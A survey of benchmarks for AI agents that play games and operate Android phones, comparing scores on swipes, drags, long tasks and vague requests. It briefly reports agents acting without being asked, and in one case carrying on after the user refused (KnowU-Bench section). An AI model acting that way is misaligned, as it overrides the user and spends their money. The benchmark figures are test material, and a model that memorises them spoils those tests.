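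The geometric mean multiplies the seven scores and takes the seventh root, so a score ten times too high changes the result by the same proportion as one ten times too low. But a single zero makes the result zero, and the geometric mean has no sensible value when scores are negative, as DQN's are.

*AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 games. It set the median human score to 100 on each game, limited scores to between 1 and 10,000, and took the geometric mean. The best model scored 8.5, but performance varied widely across games. The models made almost no progress on 30 to 40% of the games, and on most of the others they reached 10 to 30% of the human score. For example, a model that scored 25 on 65 games and the minimum of 1 on the other 35 would have a geometric mean of about 8.

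The minimum also matters more than it seems. If it were 0.1 instead of 1, the same imaginary model would score about 3.6. Only the individual game scores show whether an agent is mediocre at every game or good at some and very bad at others.

### Language models and phone games

Unlike the 2021 and 2022 agents, a language model may have learned the rules of a popular game before it first plays. There is little published evidence on how current models would do on the same kind of task, and most of it concerns games that don't advance until the player acts.

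Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Towards LLM-Based Automatic Playtest*, had OpenAI's o1-mini play CasseBonbons on an Android emulator. CasseBonbons is an open-source game similar to Candy Crush, in which the player swaps neighbouring sweets to line up three or more of the same colour. GPT-4, an older model, couldn't reliably locate the sweets in screenshots, so the researchers wrote software that recognises them and turns the board into a grid of numbers. They gave o1-mini this grid, the rules and 15 worked examples, and it named two cells to swap. The software then sent the swipe to the emulator through ADB.

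After 150 rounds, the model had 27,520 points and had reached level 8, while a rule-based testing tool had 14,560 points and had reached level 5. Monkey, a tool that touches the screen at random, took a long time to hit the start button and had no points. A reinforcement learning tool also did poorly, but it had trained for only eight minutes. Even at five actions a second, that would be 2,400 actions, compared with the ten million that the 2022 agent used for gestures alone.

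This was useful to Zhao and Tang, who wanted to find bugs. The model's play crashed the game five times, and the rule-based tool's play crashed it once. It shows less about phone use, because the model only had to choose a good swap. The software read the screen, a ready-made command performed the gesture, and the board waited for the next move. There is also no human score for comparison, so it isn't clear whether 27,520 points is good.

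AI GameStore includes many games that people play on phones, because Ying and colleagues took their ideas from the top charts of Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam. However, they rebuilt the games to run in a web browser with keyboard controls. They explain that choosing keys is something like answering a multiple-choice question, whereas it is hard to get a model to produce pointer movements. OpenAI's researchers had simplified Universe in the same way ten years earlier.

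The game also paused every second while the model planned its next five sets of key presses, one for each fifth of a second. With this help, seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played two minutes of each game, as did 106 people without the pauses. The models took 12 to 18 times as long as the people. Slow reactions were probably not the main reason for the low scores, since the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. They did worst on games that depend on memory, planning or working out unfamiliar rules. These models are no longer current, and newer ones may do much better.

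No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested current models on real-time games on an Android phone. *LOLPlay* (November 2026), which tests agents in the computer game League of Legends, lists the main benchmarks for real-time play, and none uses phone games. The phone benchmark on its list is AndroidWorld, which does not penalize late actions. It is therefore unknown how well today's best agents would do on Catch or Blockinger.

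### Real-time games on computers

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which uses a mouse and keyboard, gives some idea of what to expect. It tested twelve models on 50 tasks that continue while the model computes, such as winning a live auction or steering a snake to five apples. On the games, people succeeded in 72.0% of attempts and the best agent in 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52.2% of attempts and people in 7.3%, possibly because people needed more time to read unfamiliar instructions.

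The same team ran some models with the clock stopped while they computed. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70% of the tasks this way, compared with 14% and 24% in real time. In a third version, the clock advanced one second for every 64 tokens the model wrote, so that server speed had no effect, and the two models completed 30% and 34%. Faster hardware would therefore close only part of the gap, because the models also write too much before they act. Speed alone wasn't enough either. Jev 1.13 responded in under a second but solved only 8% of the tasks in all three of its attempts, while GPT-6 Astra solved 36%.

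*Gym-Anything-RT* slows games down as well as pausing them. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the paper's 100 small games at normal speed, 57% at one sixty-fourth of normal speed, and 75% when the game paused. At the slow setting, a ten-second response takes up only 0.16 seconds of game time, which is faster than most people react, but the model still failed many games that it could solve when they paused. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to very high lifted its pass rate only from 8% to 9% in real time, compared with 58% to 66% on versions of the games that didn't require quick reactions.

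Current models can do well on games under easier conditions. *GUI Agents for Continual Game Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 each cleared most of about 120 levels in 20 browser games. A level counts as solved if the agent clears it at least once in 5, 10 or 20 attempts, so an agent that usually loses can still score well. This is reasonable for a study of whether agents can test new games, where a few lost rounds do no harm, but the scores aren't comparable with those from a test that allows one attempt in real time.

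In Gym-Anything-RT, Astra also compensated for its slowness when it could write code. In one game, the agent has to enter a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. Astra wrote a script that found the keys in the picture and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. With such scripts, its pass rate in real time rose from 9% to 31%. Like the 2022 agent, this setup has one part that decides what to do and another that carries it out quickly. The 2022 agent learned its gestures once and used them in every game, whereas Astra had to write a new script for each game. If a phone benchmark allowed this, its scores would partly measure programming and would not be comparable with those of agents that have to touch the screen themselves.

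## What language-model agents score on everyday phone tasks

Language-model agents do much better on everyday phone tasks than on real-time games. Most everyday tasks don't require quick reactions, and the agent receives its goal in words. On AndroidWorld, the best reported score rose from 30.6% in 2024 to over 90% by late 2025. On four newer, harder benchmarks, the best agents completed between 37% and 60% of the tasks.

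### AndroidWorld's first scores

In 2024, people completed 80.0% of AndroidWorld's tasks. Rawles and colleagues compared them with three agents, each run with one or more language models: M3A, a simpler version called M3A-Simple, and SeeAct, which other researchers had designed for websites.

| Harness | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3A, list of screen elements only | 30.6% | 19.4% | 9.5% |
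| M3A, list and numbered screenshots | 25.4% | 22.8% | – |
| M3A-Simple, list of screen elements only | 19.8% | 14.7% | 3.4% |
| SeeAct, list and numbered screenshots | 15.5% | – | – |

With the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, the score ranged from 15.5% to 30.6%, so the harness could double it. M3A goes through four stages in every step:

1. *Propose.* The model receives the instruction, the actions it may choose, some guidelines for operating a phone, the current screen and its notes on earlier steps. It writes down its reasoning and one action, such as clicking element 7.
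2. *Execute.* The software carries out the action on the phone.
3. *Compare.* The model receives the action, the reasoning behind it, and the screen before and after.
4. *Summarise.* The model writes a short note on what it intended, whether the action worked, why it may have failed and what to try next.

The notes are the agent's record of the attempt. If the agent taps Save and the screen stays the same, it can write this down, which makes it less likely to tap Save again. But if it reads a price and doesn't write it down, it loses the price once the screen changes.

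M3A-Simple, which omits the guidelines and the comparison stage, scored 10.8 points lower than the full M3A with GPT-4 Turbo. On the small MiniWoB++ web tasks, however, M3A-Simple scored 67.7% and the full M3A scored 59.7% when both used only the list. The extra prompting seems to help with real apps and may hurt performance on simple pages.

SeeAct decided what to do before it received the list of available elements, so it often failed to choose a suitable action. It also recorded its actions but not their results. In long lists, it kept scrolling until it ran out of steps.

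M3A also overlooked visual cues, rarely recovered from typing errors, and had trouble selecting text precisely. It couldn't remember information while copying text between apps or multiplying numbers. It failed some very simple tasks, such as confirming that Wi-Fi was on. When M3A misunderstood an app, it seldom explored it to learn how it worked, as a person would.

### AndroidWorld scores in 2025 and 2026

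Developers have since reported much higher scores:

| Agent | Models | Date | Score | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | the same | October 2025 | 69.7% | one |
| Surfer 2 | o3 and Holo1.5-72B | October 2025 | 87.1% | one |
| DroidRun | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 91.4% | one |
| AskUI's agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 | October 2025 | 94.8% | one |
| AGI-0 | not published | October 2025 | 97.4% | one |
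| H Company's agent | Holo4-35B-A3B | September 2026 | 77.6% | mean of 2 to 4 runs |
| H Company's agent | Holo4-27B | September 2026 | 85.1% | mean of 2 to 4 runs |
| Midscene | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2026 | 93.1% | one |

Most of these agents scored above the human score of 80.0%, but this doesn't make them better than people at using phones, for reasons given in a later section.

In 2024 the best agent used a list of on-screen elements and no screenshots. By October 2025, Surfer 2, AskUI's agent, AGI-0 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use all used screenshots alone, while DroidRun used both. Agents no longer need the list to score well on this benchmark.

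Scores in the table don't rise steadily over time, because the agents differ in design as well as age. H Company's Surfer 2 scored higher in 2025 than its Holo4 did a year later, but Surfer 2 combined H Company's own model with OpenAI's o3. The Holo4 models are small and cheap to run. A task costs about 8 cents with Holo4-27B and 7 cents with Holo4-35B-A3B, according to LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results. H Company recommends the 35B-A3B model for quick responses and the 27B model for complex tasks with many steps.

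The harness still affects scores a great deal. DroidRun's score rose from 63.0% to 78.4% in September 2025 and to 91.4% in October, and it used the same two models for the last two scores. Lee and colleagues' screen-only agent, which also used Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 69.8% on AndroidWorld, 23 points below the interface automation tool Midscene.

Some of that gap comes from changes to the test. Midscene's developers adjusted a few of AndroidWorld's success checks to fit what the tasks intended, and made the environment more stable. They gave a drawing task a thicker brush so that the colour would register reliably, and let the software read a web page's success message more than once in case the accessibility tree was out of date. These changes are sensible, but other agents took the test without them. They are unlikely to explain the whole gap, which is about 27 of the 116 tasks.

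Several developers also publish a score called *pass@k*, the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. If an agent solves a task with probability p each time, its chance of passing at least once is

$$P(\text{pass in } k \text{ attempts})=1-(1-p)^k$$

An agent that solves a task half the time has an 87.5% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts. Midscene solved 108 tasks on the first attempt, 111 within two and 113 within three, so its pass@3 is 97.4%. Surfer 2 reached 93.1% within three attempts. H Company instead reports Holo4's average score across runs, and averaging over more runs makes a score more reliable without raising it.

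AndroidWorld scores are now so high that the benchmark can hardly separate the best agents. MobileWorld, a newer benchmark, adds longer tasks, tasks that span several apps, and conversations with the user. Midscene with Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 92 (78.6%) of the 117 MobileWorld tasks that need only the screen. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gives 82.1% for an agent trained by reinforcement learning on attempts of more than 100 turns, in over 10,000 environments at once. The same agent scored 97.5% on AndroidDaily, where Sui and colleagues' best agent had reached 62.0%. The two scores may not come from the same version of AndroidDaily, which also has an earlier version with 235 tasks.

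### Four harder benchmarks

Four groups of researchers published benchmarks in 2026 that differ from AndroidWorld in the apps, the requests or both.

*AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses imitations of 17 popular apps, including WeChat, Amazon, Spotify and Uber Eats. AI coding agents wrote the imitations from specifications and screenshots, and developers corrected them. Every attempt starts from the same data, which would be impossible with the real services. The imitations look close to the real apps but not identical. In a blind comparison of screenshots, people couldn't decide which app was real in 46.3% of cases, and when they did choose, they picked the imitation 19.0% of the time. The benchmark has 557 tasks, and the researchers tested 19 agents.

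*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) keeps AndroidWorld's apps, adds seven, and bases its 149 tasks on what users might want instead of what the apps can do. A user may ask whether an app has a certain feature, change the request halfway through, or give an instruction that contradicts what is on the phone. The agents received only screenshots.

*MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on real phones with 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese apps. The tasks fall into five groups: basic tasks in popular apps, similar tasks in less common apps, tasks of at least 20 steps, tasks that require exploring an app, and the basic tasks repeated with disruptions such as pop-ups. After each round, an agent undoes the changes, for instance by emptying the shopping cart.

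*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can act on a particular user's preferences. The agent receives a log of the user's past phone activity and can question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o. Of the 192 tasks, 42 have explicit instructions and 86 have vague ones, such as "order lunch for me today". The other 64 have no instruction, so the agent has to decide whether to act.

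| Benchmark | Best agent | Score | Where it mainly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppSim-Bench | Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.3% | Long tasks and numerical conditions |
| VenusBench-Mobile | Gemini 3 Pro with UI-Venus-72B | 36.9% | Contradictory requests and changing screens |
| MobileBench-OL | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.9% | Tasks of 20 steps or more |
| KnowU-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% | Asking about the user's preferences |

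Newer models would probably do better on all four. This applies most to MobileBench-OL, where the strongest commercial model in the test was GPT-4o.

### Long tasks

Rawles and colleagues had annotators carry out AndroidWorld's tasks, rate their difficulty and estimate the number of steps. The number of steps is the easier of the two to compare across benchmarks. Feng and colleagues sorted the AppSim-Bench tasks by the steps a person needed:

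| Model | Up to 5 steps | 6 to 10 steps | 11 or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 54.3% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 52.9% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.2% | 52.1% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.2% | 14.3% | 1.5% |

All 19 agents did worse with each increase in length. The obvious explanation is that every extra step is another chance to make a mistake, but a rough calculation suggests that this is only part of it. Suppose the tasks in the three groups take 4, 8 and 15 steps on average, and every step has the same chance of success. Opus 4.7's score on the short tasks then implies

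$$p=0.589^{1/4}\approx 0.876,\qquad p^8\approx 0.35,\qquad p^{15}\approx 0.14$$

The model scored 54.3% and 28.1% on the longer groups, well above these predictions. So a good share of the failures on short tasks probably have causes that don't become more likely as tasks get longer, such as misunderstanding the instruction. Agents can also correct some of their mistakes, which the calculation leaves out.

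MobileBench-OL's longest tasks take people about 23 steps on average. UI-TARS-1.5-7B finished 15.0% of them but met 45.3% of the individual conditions for success, so it often did a good part of the work without completing the task. In 15 of its 51 failures, it omitted a detail or got one wrong. In 13 it couldn't find the right place on the screen, and in 10 it couldn't find the right function in the app. It left out a whole subtask only four times.

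Many long attempts end in a loop. In AppSim-Bench, 2,036 of the 10,583 attempts used up all 50 permitted steps, and only nine of those succeeded. In 83% of the attempts that ran out of steps, the agent made the same move at least three times in a row. Repetition is sometimes useful, as when a person swipes through a long list, but in these attempts it nearly always went with failure, as it had with SeeAct two years earlier.

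The best agents got stuck less often. Opus 4.7 ran out of steps 33 times, compared with 253 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even when Opus 4.7 succeeded, it used about twice as many actions as a person.

### Information from several screens

A phone shows little at once, so an agent often has to remember one screen while working on another. In VenusBench-Mobile, 34 tasks require the agent to gather and compare information across many pages, videos, PDFs or images. Gemini 3 Pro, which planned the steps while UI-Venus-72B located the targets on screen, completed 14 of them. GUI-Owl-7B, a small model trained to operate screens, completed one.

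Gong and colleagues rated how much each task depends on perception, understanding, decision-making, memory and skill in carrying out actions. They identified memory as the most severe bottleneck. Small open models scored near zero on tasks that need a lot of memory.

Agents struggle with numbers even when they read them correctly. AppSim-Bench has 183 tasks that involve counting, calculating or comparing. GPT-5.5 got 57.8% of the calculations right but only 33.3% of the tasks that apply a numerical limit, such as considering only products below a certain price. Opus 4.7 scored highest on the numerical-limit tasks, at 42.9%. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 21 such tasks, so the ranking is uncertain, but most of the other models scored below 15%.

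Feng and colleagues checked 1,287 steps from numerical tasks by hand and found one in which the agent had misread the screen. Almost all the failures came from what it did with the numbers afterwards. The check covered a single app, though, and Gong and colleagues list perception as a main cause of failure on VenusBench-Mobile. Differences between the tasks probably explain some of this disagreement. Gemini 3 Pro failed all ten VenusBench-Mobile tasks in which the agent has to watch for something that changes, such as an incoming message or how long an audio recording has been running.

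### Vague and contradictory requests

Some vague instructions in VenusBench-Mobile leave out the name of the app, as when a user wants to unpack a zip file and doesn't mention ZipXtract. The agent can find the right app by looking around the phone, and Gemini 3 Pro completed 9 of these 16 tasks.

A request for lunch leaves out details such as the user's preferred delivery app, dietary restrictions and budget, which are not on the screen either. On KnowU-Bench, Sonnet 4.6 completed 94.4% of the easy tasks and 70.8% of the hard tasks that came with explicit instructions. It completed 44.2% of the tasks that depend on the user's preferences.

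Chen and colleagues sorted all the failures by hand. Of Sonnet 4.6's 48 failures on the preference tasks, 32 happened because it didn't ask enough, 13 because it met only some of the preferences, and one because it got a preference wrong. Only two came from trouble operating the phone. Sonnet 4.6 asked an average of 0.4 questions per task. Asking more questions isn't enough on its own, since Seed 2.0 Pro asked about twice as many and did worse.

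An attempt counts as successful in these figures only if it earns over 99% of the available points. Sonnet 4.6 earned about 79% on average, so many of its orders were nearly right. Whether a nearly right order is good enough depends on which preference the agent missed. Someone might accept a different restaurant but not an ingredient they can't eat.

Tasks without an instruction test whether the agent can judge when to act. For example, when a user arrives at the office in the morning, the agent could order the usual coffee, ask first or do nothing. Sonnet 4.6 failed 20 of the 64 tasks. It acted when it shouldn't have in 12, did nothing when it should have acted in 4, carried on after the user had refused in 1, and made navigation errors in 3.

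The overall score doesn't show whether an agent acts too often or too rarely, because an agent that does nothing passes every task in which doing nothing is correct. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B did nothing in 73.7% of the cases where it should have, but intervened in only 31.8% of the cases where it was needed. Acting unnecessarily is worse for the user than failing to help, because it spends their money.

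Contradictory instructions are even harder for agents. One VenusBench-Mobile task asks the agent to delete "all 3 notes" in a folder that contains four, and the correct response is to ask the user what to do. Gemini 3 Pro passed 1 of the 22 tasks of this kind, and GPT-5.1 passed none. MAI-UI-8B, a much smaller model, did best with 3. Most benchmarks wouldn't reveal this weakness because their instructions always match what is on the phone, so the agent never needs to ask.

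### Unfamiliar apps and layouts

MobileBench-OL tests agents in both popular and less common apps. The tasks take a person 5.6 steps on average in the popular apps and 5.4 in the less common ones. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 61.0% of the tasks in popular apps and 41.8% in less common apps, and the other agents also did worse in the less common apps. Since the tasks are about equally long, most of the drop probably comes from screens that look different, though other differences between the tasks may also contribute.

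A function can also be hard to find in an app. Contacting customer service in the video app Bilibili takes only four steps, but Wu and colleagues rate it as hard because the user has to guess which menu contains the option and then scroll. They rate opening the scanner in the news app Toutiao as easy, although it takes six steps, because the user only has to recognise an icon. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 8 of the 13 easy tasks of this kind, 10 of the 24 medium ones and 5 of the 23 hard ones.

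Pop-ups hurt the agent's performance most. It completed about 60% of tasks when the phone was slow, ignored an action, or carried it out twice, but only 41.6% when a pop-up blocked the screen. To continue, it had to find and tap the correct close button.

Gong and colleagues changed the conditions more systematically. They took 20 tasks and ran each in five versions:

| Version | Gemini 3 Pro with UI-Venus-72B | GPT-5.1 with UI-Venus-72B |
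|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Instruction in Chinese | 7 | 3 |
| Instruction in different English words | 5 | 7 |
| Dark colour theme | 7 | 6 |
| Tablet held sideways | 6 | 4 |
| All five versions | 3 | 1 |

Their conclusion that even the strongest agents have almost no success once conditions vary is stronger than the table supports. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well in most versions as in the original. The last row is low partly because the agent solved few tasks to begin with, and it couldn't have passed all five versions of more than five tasks. If its successes in different versions had been independent, it would have passed all five versions of about 0.3% of tasks. It passed all five for 15%, so it tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

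The small open models had more trouble with the tablet. GUI-Owl-7B went from 3 tasks to none and UI-Venus-7B from 3 to 1, probably because developers train such models mainly on upright phone screens. With 20 tasks, though, a difference of one or two could be due to chance.

### Why scores from different benchmarks can't be subtracted

Holo4-27B scored 85.1% on AndroidWorld, and Opus 4.7 scored 50.3% on AppSim-Bench. The gap between these scores is hard to interpret because the two evaluations used different models, harnesses, apps, step limits and success checks.

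Comparing the same model on two benchmarks removes only one of these differences:

| Model | KnowU-Bench | AppSim-Bench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% | 27.3% | 33.1 points lower |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.3% | 49.6% | 5.3 points higher |

Sonnet 4.6 scores much lower on AppSim-Bench than on KnowU-Bench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scores slightly higher, and their ranking reverses. One reason may be the harness. Feng and colleagues ran both models in a simplified M3A that calls the model only once per step, and Sonnet 4.6 often got stuck in it. Another possible reason is that KnowU-Bench rewards asking good questions, which AppSim-Bench doesn't test.

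Gong and colleagues find that success rates average around 50 percentage points lower on their own benchmark than on AndroidWorld. MAI-UI-8B, for example, fell from 70.7% on AndroidWorld to 12.8%. Since the models are the same, this is good evidence that the new tasks are harder for them, but it doesn't show which change made them harder.

Differences within one benchmark are easier to interpret. Sixteen of the VenusBench-Mobile tasks are AndroidWorld tasks with an interruption added, such as an incoming call or an app crash. Gemini 3 Pro with UI-Venus-72B completed 12 of these 16 (75%) and 43 of the other 133 (32%). The agent, the harness and the type of phone were the same, so apart from chance, the 43-point gap comes from the tasks. The gap would probably be wider without the interruptions.

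## How well current agents swipe, drag and set sliders

Most everyday phone tasks can be done with taps and typing alone. In tests of dragging alone, the best general-purpose models of 2025 and early 2026 often failed about three-quarters of the time. Most of these tests use desktop programs or web pages, so they are only indirect evidence about phones. The exceptions are SwipeBench, which tests swipes in phone apps, and nine drawing tasks in VenusBench-Mobile.

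### Two points and nothing in between

AndroidEnv's raw actions let an agent look at a new picture of the screen before each touch of a drag, but most current agents issue the whole movement as a single command. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) describes a typical one for phones, SWIPE(x, y, x′, y′), which contains only the start and end positions. The phone simulator in *MobileGym* (2026) also moves the finger between two points the agent names, either as a swipe, which has inertia, so the content can keep gliding after the finger lifts, or as a drag, which has none.

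Common tools for controlling phones define a swipe by its start and end. *SwipeGen* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) found this in ADB and in two testing tools, UIAutomator and Appium. ADB and Appium also let the programmer set a duration. *PrecogUI* (2026) reports that agents generally assume a single finger and a single attempt, which makes them fragile when an app needs a pinch or a precisely timed gesture.

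A movement planned in full beforehand is *open-loop*. In *closed-loop* control, each new position depends on the latest picture:

$$\text{open loop: } (p_{\text{start}},\,p_{\text{end}})=\pi(o_0,\,q)\qquad\qquad \text{closed loop: } p_{t+1}=\pi(o_0,\ldots,o_t,\,q)$$

Here o is a screenshot, q is the instruction and p is a finger position. An open-loop agent makes only one decision per gesture, which helps when the model is slow. But if it grabs the wrong spot or stops too early, it can detect the mistake only after the finger has left the screen.

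### When the agent has to watch

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Move*, built a set of artificial mouse tasks that show when watching helps. In the ordinary drag task, the agent moves a shape onto a matching outline, and the shape follows the pointer exactly. In the harder version, the pointer stays in the middle of the screen, the view moves instead, and the shape moves by some multiple k of each mouse movement:

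$$\Delta_{\text{shape}} = k\,\Delta_{\text{mouse}}$$

The value of k changes with each attempt, and the first screen doesn't show it. Suppose the shape is 300 pixels from its outline. The agent moves the mouse 100 pixels and the shape moves 60, so k is 0.6. To cover the remaining 240 pixels, the agent must move the mouse another 240 / 0.6 = 400 pixels. An agent that dragged the mouse 300 pixels would leave the shape 120 pixels short.

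GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 completed all 150 ordinary drags. On the harder version, Astra completed 2.0% and Opus 5 completed none. Their interfaces let them look between movements, but agents sometimes moved and pressed the button without checking the result of the movement. When Lu and colleagues told Astra to explore first and described the unusual view, its successes rose from 1 to 11 out of 50.

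They also trained a model with 9 billion parameters on two kinds of demonstration. When each drag was one command, the model completed 100% of the ordinary drags and none of the harder ones. When it moved, pressed and released in separate steps, with a new screenshot after each, it completed 96.0% of the ordinary drags and 41.3% of the harder ones. Further training with reinforcement learning raised its completion rate on the harder drags to 92.0%.

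A start point and an end point are enough to specify a drag when the object follows the pointer exactly, as an icon usually follows a finger on a touchscreen. Flings are less predictable because two swipes with the same start and end can scroll a list by different distances, depending on the finger's speed. An agent may not know beforehand how far a list will glide in a particular app.

### Drags from a single screenshot

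*DragOn* (Bout, Langevin and Riochet, 2026), from H Company, tests models on several kinds of drag. A model receives one screenshot and an instruction, such as highlighting a sentence, and returns the start and end points of the drag, both of which must be in the right place. The 1,000 test drags are divided equally among four categories, and the screenshots show documents, spreadsheets, slides and web pages, not phones.

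| Model | Highlight text | Select cells | Move a slider | Resize or rotate | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.6% | 37.2% | 57.2% | 8.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2% | 28.0% | 45.6% | 20.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 1.6% | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| The same Qwen model, trained on drags | 33.2% | 13.2% | 62.8% | 32.0% | 35.3% |

Extra training raised a much smaller model's score from 2.3% to 35.3%, above both larger models. Bout and colleagues attribute the weakness of current models largely to a lack of examples. The largest collection they list for learning to click has 13 million examples, while an earlier one for dragging across text has 161,000. The researchers produced 3.5 million more by generating pages. The program that draws a page already has the position of every letter and slider, so nobody has to mark the right answers by hand.

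The trained model may have improved partly by learning the test's conventions. To widen a shape on a slide, a user can drag its right edge and let go anywhere along a vertical line, because only the horizontal distance counts. DragOn accepts a release only inside a small box at one point on that line. An agent that ended 60 pixels too low would get the width right in a real slide program but fail the test. The training examples followed the same convention, so the trained model could learn it, while the others had to guess.

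Resizing also has a tight tolerance, with a target box only 5% of the shape's width and height. When Bout and colleagues widened the accepted region to 15% of the slide's dimensions, their trained model's score rose from 32.0% to 57.2%, and they conclude that most remaining errors are small. That conclusion fits their own model better than Claude Opus 4.7, which rose only from 8.8% to 16.0%. Because Claude still fails most of the time with the wider region, it probably grabs the wrong handle or drags to a point far from the target.

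Astra and Opus 5, which are newer than the models in the table, might do considerably better. But their perfect scores on ordinary drags come from a task with a plainly visible shape and outline, which is easier than selecting three letters in the middle of a word.

### Swipes on phones

SwipeBench is the closest test to the subject of phone gestures. Wang and colleagues collected 382 swipes from 16 newly released phone apps, so that models were unlikely to have seen the apps in training. Each example has a screenshot and an instruction for a single swipe. A swipe passes only if it meets every condition:

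- The start is within 220 units of the recorded one, on a screen rescaled to 1,000 by 1,000 units. If the swipe scrolls a region such as a list, it must also start inside that region.
- The end is within 220 units of the recorded one.
- The direction matches.
- If the swipe scrolls a region, its duration falls in the right class, fast (about 150 milliseconds) or slow (about 500).

The test therefore covers position and, roughly, speed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't score the shape of the path or changes of speed along the way. They call a swipe "human-like" if it has the effect the user wanted.

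The conditions for passing are generous, since 220 units are 238 pixels across or 528 pixels down on a phone with 1080 by 2400 pixels. Even so, the best existing model, UI-TARS with 2 billion parameters, had a pass rate of 52.1%. Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters had a pass rate of 24.9%, which rose to 61.3% after training on 927 swipes and 579 taps. Of the trained model's failures, 69% were swipes outside the region that would respond, 25% had the wrong distance, and 6% had the wrong direction. All the models tested were small, so the results don't show how well the strongest models swipe.

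Training data is again part of the explanation. Wang and colleagues examined five collections of recorded actions. Swipes made up between 2.0% and 21.4% of the actions, depending on the collection, and none of the five recorded how long a swipe lasted.

Drawing on a phone is harder still. In nine VenusBench-Mobile tasks, the agent has to draw something, such as the letter A or a red circle around a banana in a photo. Gong and colleagues tested nine agents, and none completed more than one of these tasks. An agent that can only drag in straight lines can draw an A in three strokes, but it needs many short, accurately placed strokes to draw a circle.

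### Curved paths

*ShowUI-π* (Hu, Lin and Shou, 2025) tested how well agents follow curved paths and make other continuous movements on desktop computers. Its benchmark, ScreenDrag, has 505 drags, divided equally among moving files, editing PowerPoint slides, arranging video clips in Premiere Pro, writing by hand and solving captchas.

They also built a closed-loop model, ShowUI-π, with only 450 million parameters. It predicts the next 20 positions of the pointer, moves to the first, receives a new picture and predicts again. It generates the positions by flow matching, which starts from random positions and gradually shifts them into a plausible path.

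The model followed the recorded path more closely when it looked more often. Its average distance from the path was 205 pixels when it moved through five positions before looking again, and 159 pixels when it looked after every position. About 79% of endpoints were within 20 pixels of the recorded ones in both cases.

ScreenDrag also has an interactive version in which the picture changes as the agent drags. These are its success rates:

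| Kind of drag | ShowUI-π | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | OpenCUA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving files | 13.1% | 86.1% | 99.0% |
| PowerPoint | 22.9% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| Premiere Pro | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Captchas | 55.9% | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| Handwriting | 34.3% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 27.0% | 22.2% | 22.0% |

The agents have similar overall scores but succeed on very different tasks. OpenCUA-7B, which gives its actions as text, almost never fails at dragging files, because a straight line is enough. Handwriting requires a curve, and a rotating captcha requires the agent to stop at the right moment.

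Some of the low scores have other causes. Gemini kept calling a tool that opens a browser when it was supposed to write by hand, and OpenAI's Operator refused to solve captchas. The interactive version of the test also uses recordings instead of running the real programs. It shows the matching picture if the agent's position is within 20 pixels of the recorded one, so an agent that takes a different but valid route can get lost. ShowUI-π was trained on 20,000 drags in the same five areas, which probably helps it stay close to the recordings.

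### Knowing where to let go

In Scratch, a programming language for children, users build programs by dragging blocks until they snap together. In *See, Plan, Snap*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested models on 83 Scratch programming tasks in a desktop browser. The best model completed 78.3% of the tasks when it could connect blocks by command, but the best agent completed 14.5% when it had to use the mouse.

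To find out why, the team made 60 tasks that each need a single drag. GPT-5 completed 14 of them (23.3%) at the first attempt and 21 (35.0%) within three. Qwen3-VL-32B completed 16 at the first attempt. If GPT-5's failures had been independent, it would have completed about 55% of the tasks (1 − 0.767³) within three attempts, but it mostly failed on the same tasks each time.

GPT-5 had particular trouble with the end of the drag. When the researchers gave it the starting position, it grabbed a valid place 99% of the time but let go at a valid place only 30% of the time. It also answered 90.5% of 200 questions about Scratch screenshots correctly, and Zhang, Ye and colleagues conclude that models perceive the blocks well enough but fail at precise execution. However, written rules about how to grab and connect blocks raised GPT-5's success within three attempts from 35.0% to 51.7%. Rules can't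 make its movements more precise, so some of the failures probably came from not knowing where to aim.

Agents have similar trouble on web pages. *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) uses 65 imitation websites to test ten small open models on seven groups of skills. Drags and gestures were the weakest group for every model, with 12.4% success on average, compared with 38.0% for the next weakest. Only 17 items test these skills (11 sliders and 6 signatures), so the average represents 21 successes in 170 attempts. The gap is too wide to be chance, but there are too few items to rank individual models reliably on this group.

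In 72% of the failed attempts, the agent reached the right slider or signature box but went wrong during the gesture or just after it. When agents did set a slider exactly, they often avoided dragging by pressing the arrow keys or typing the number, which phone apps usually don't allow.

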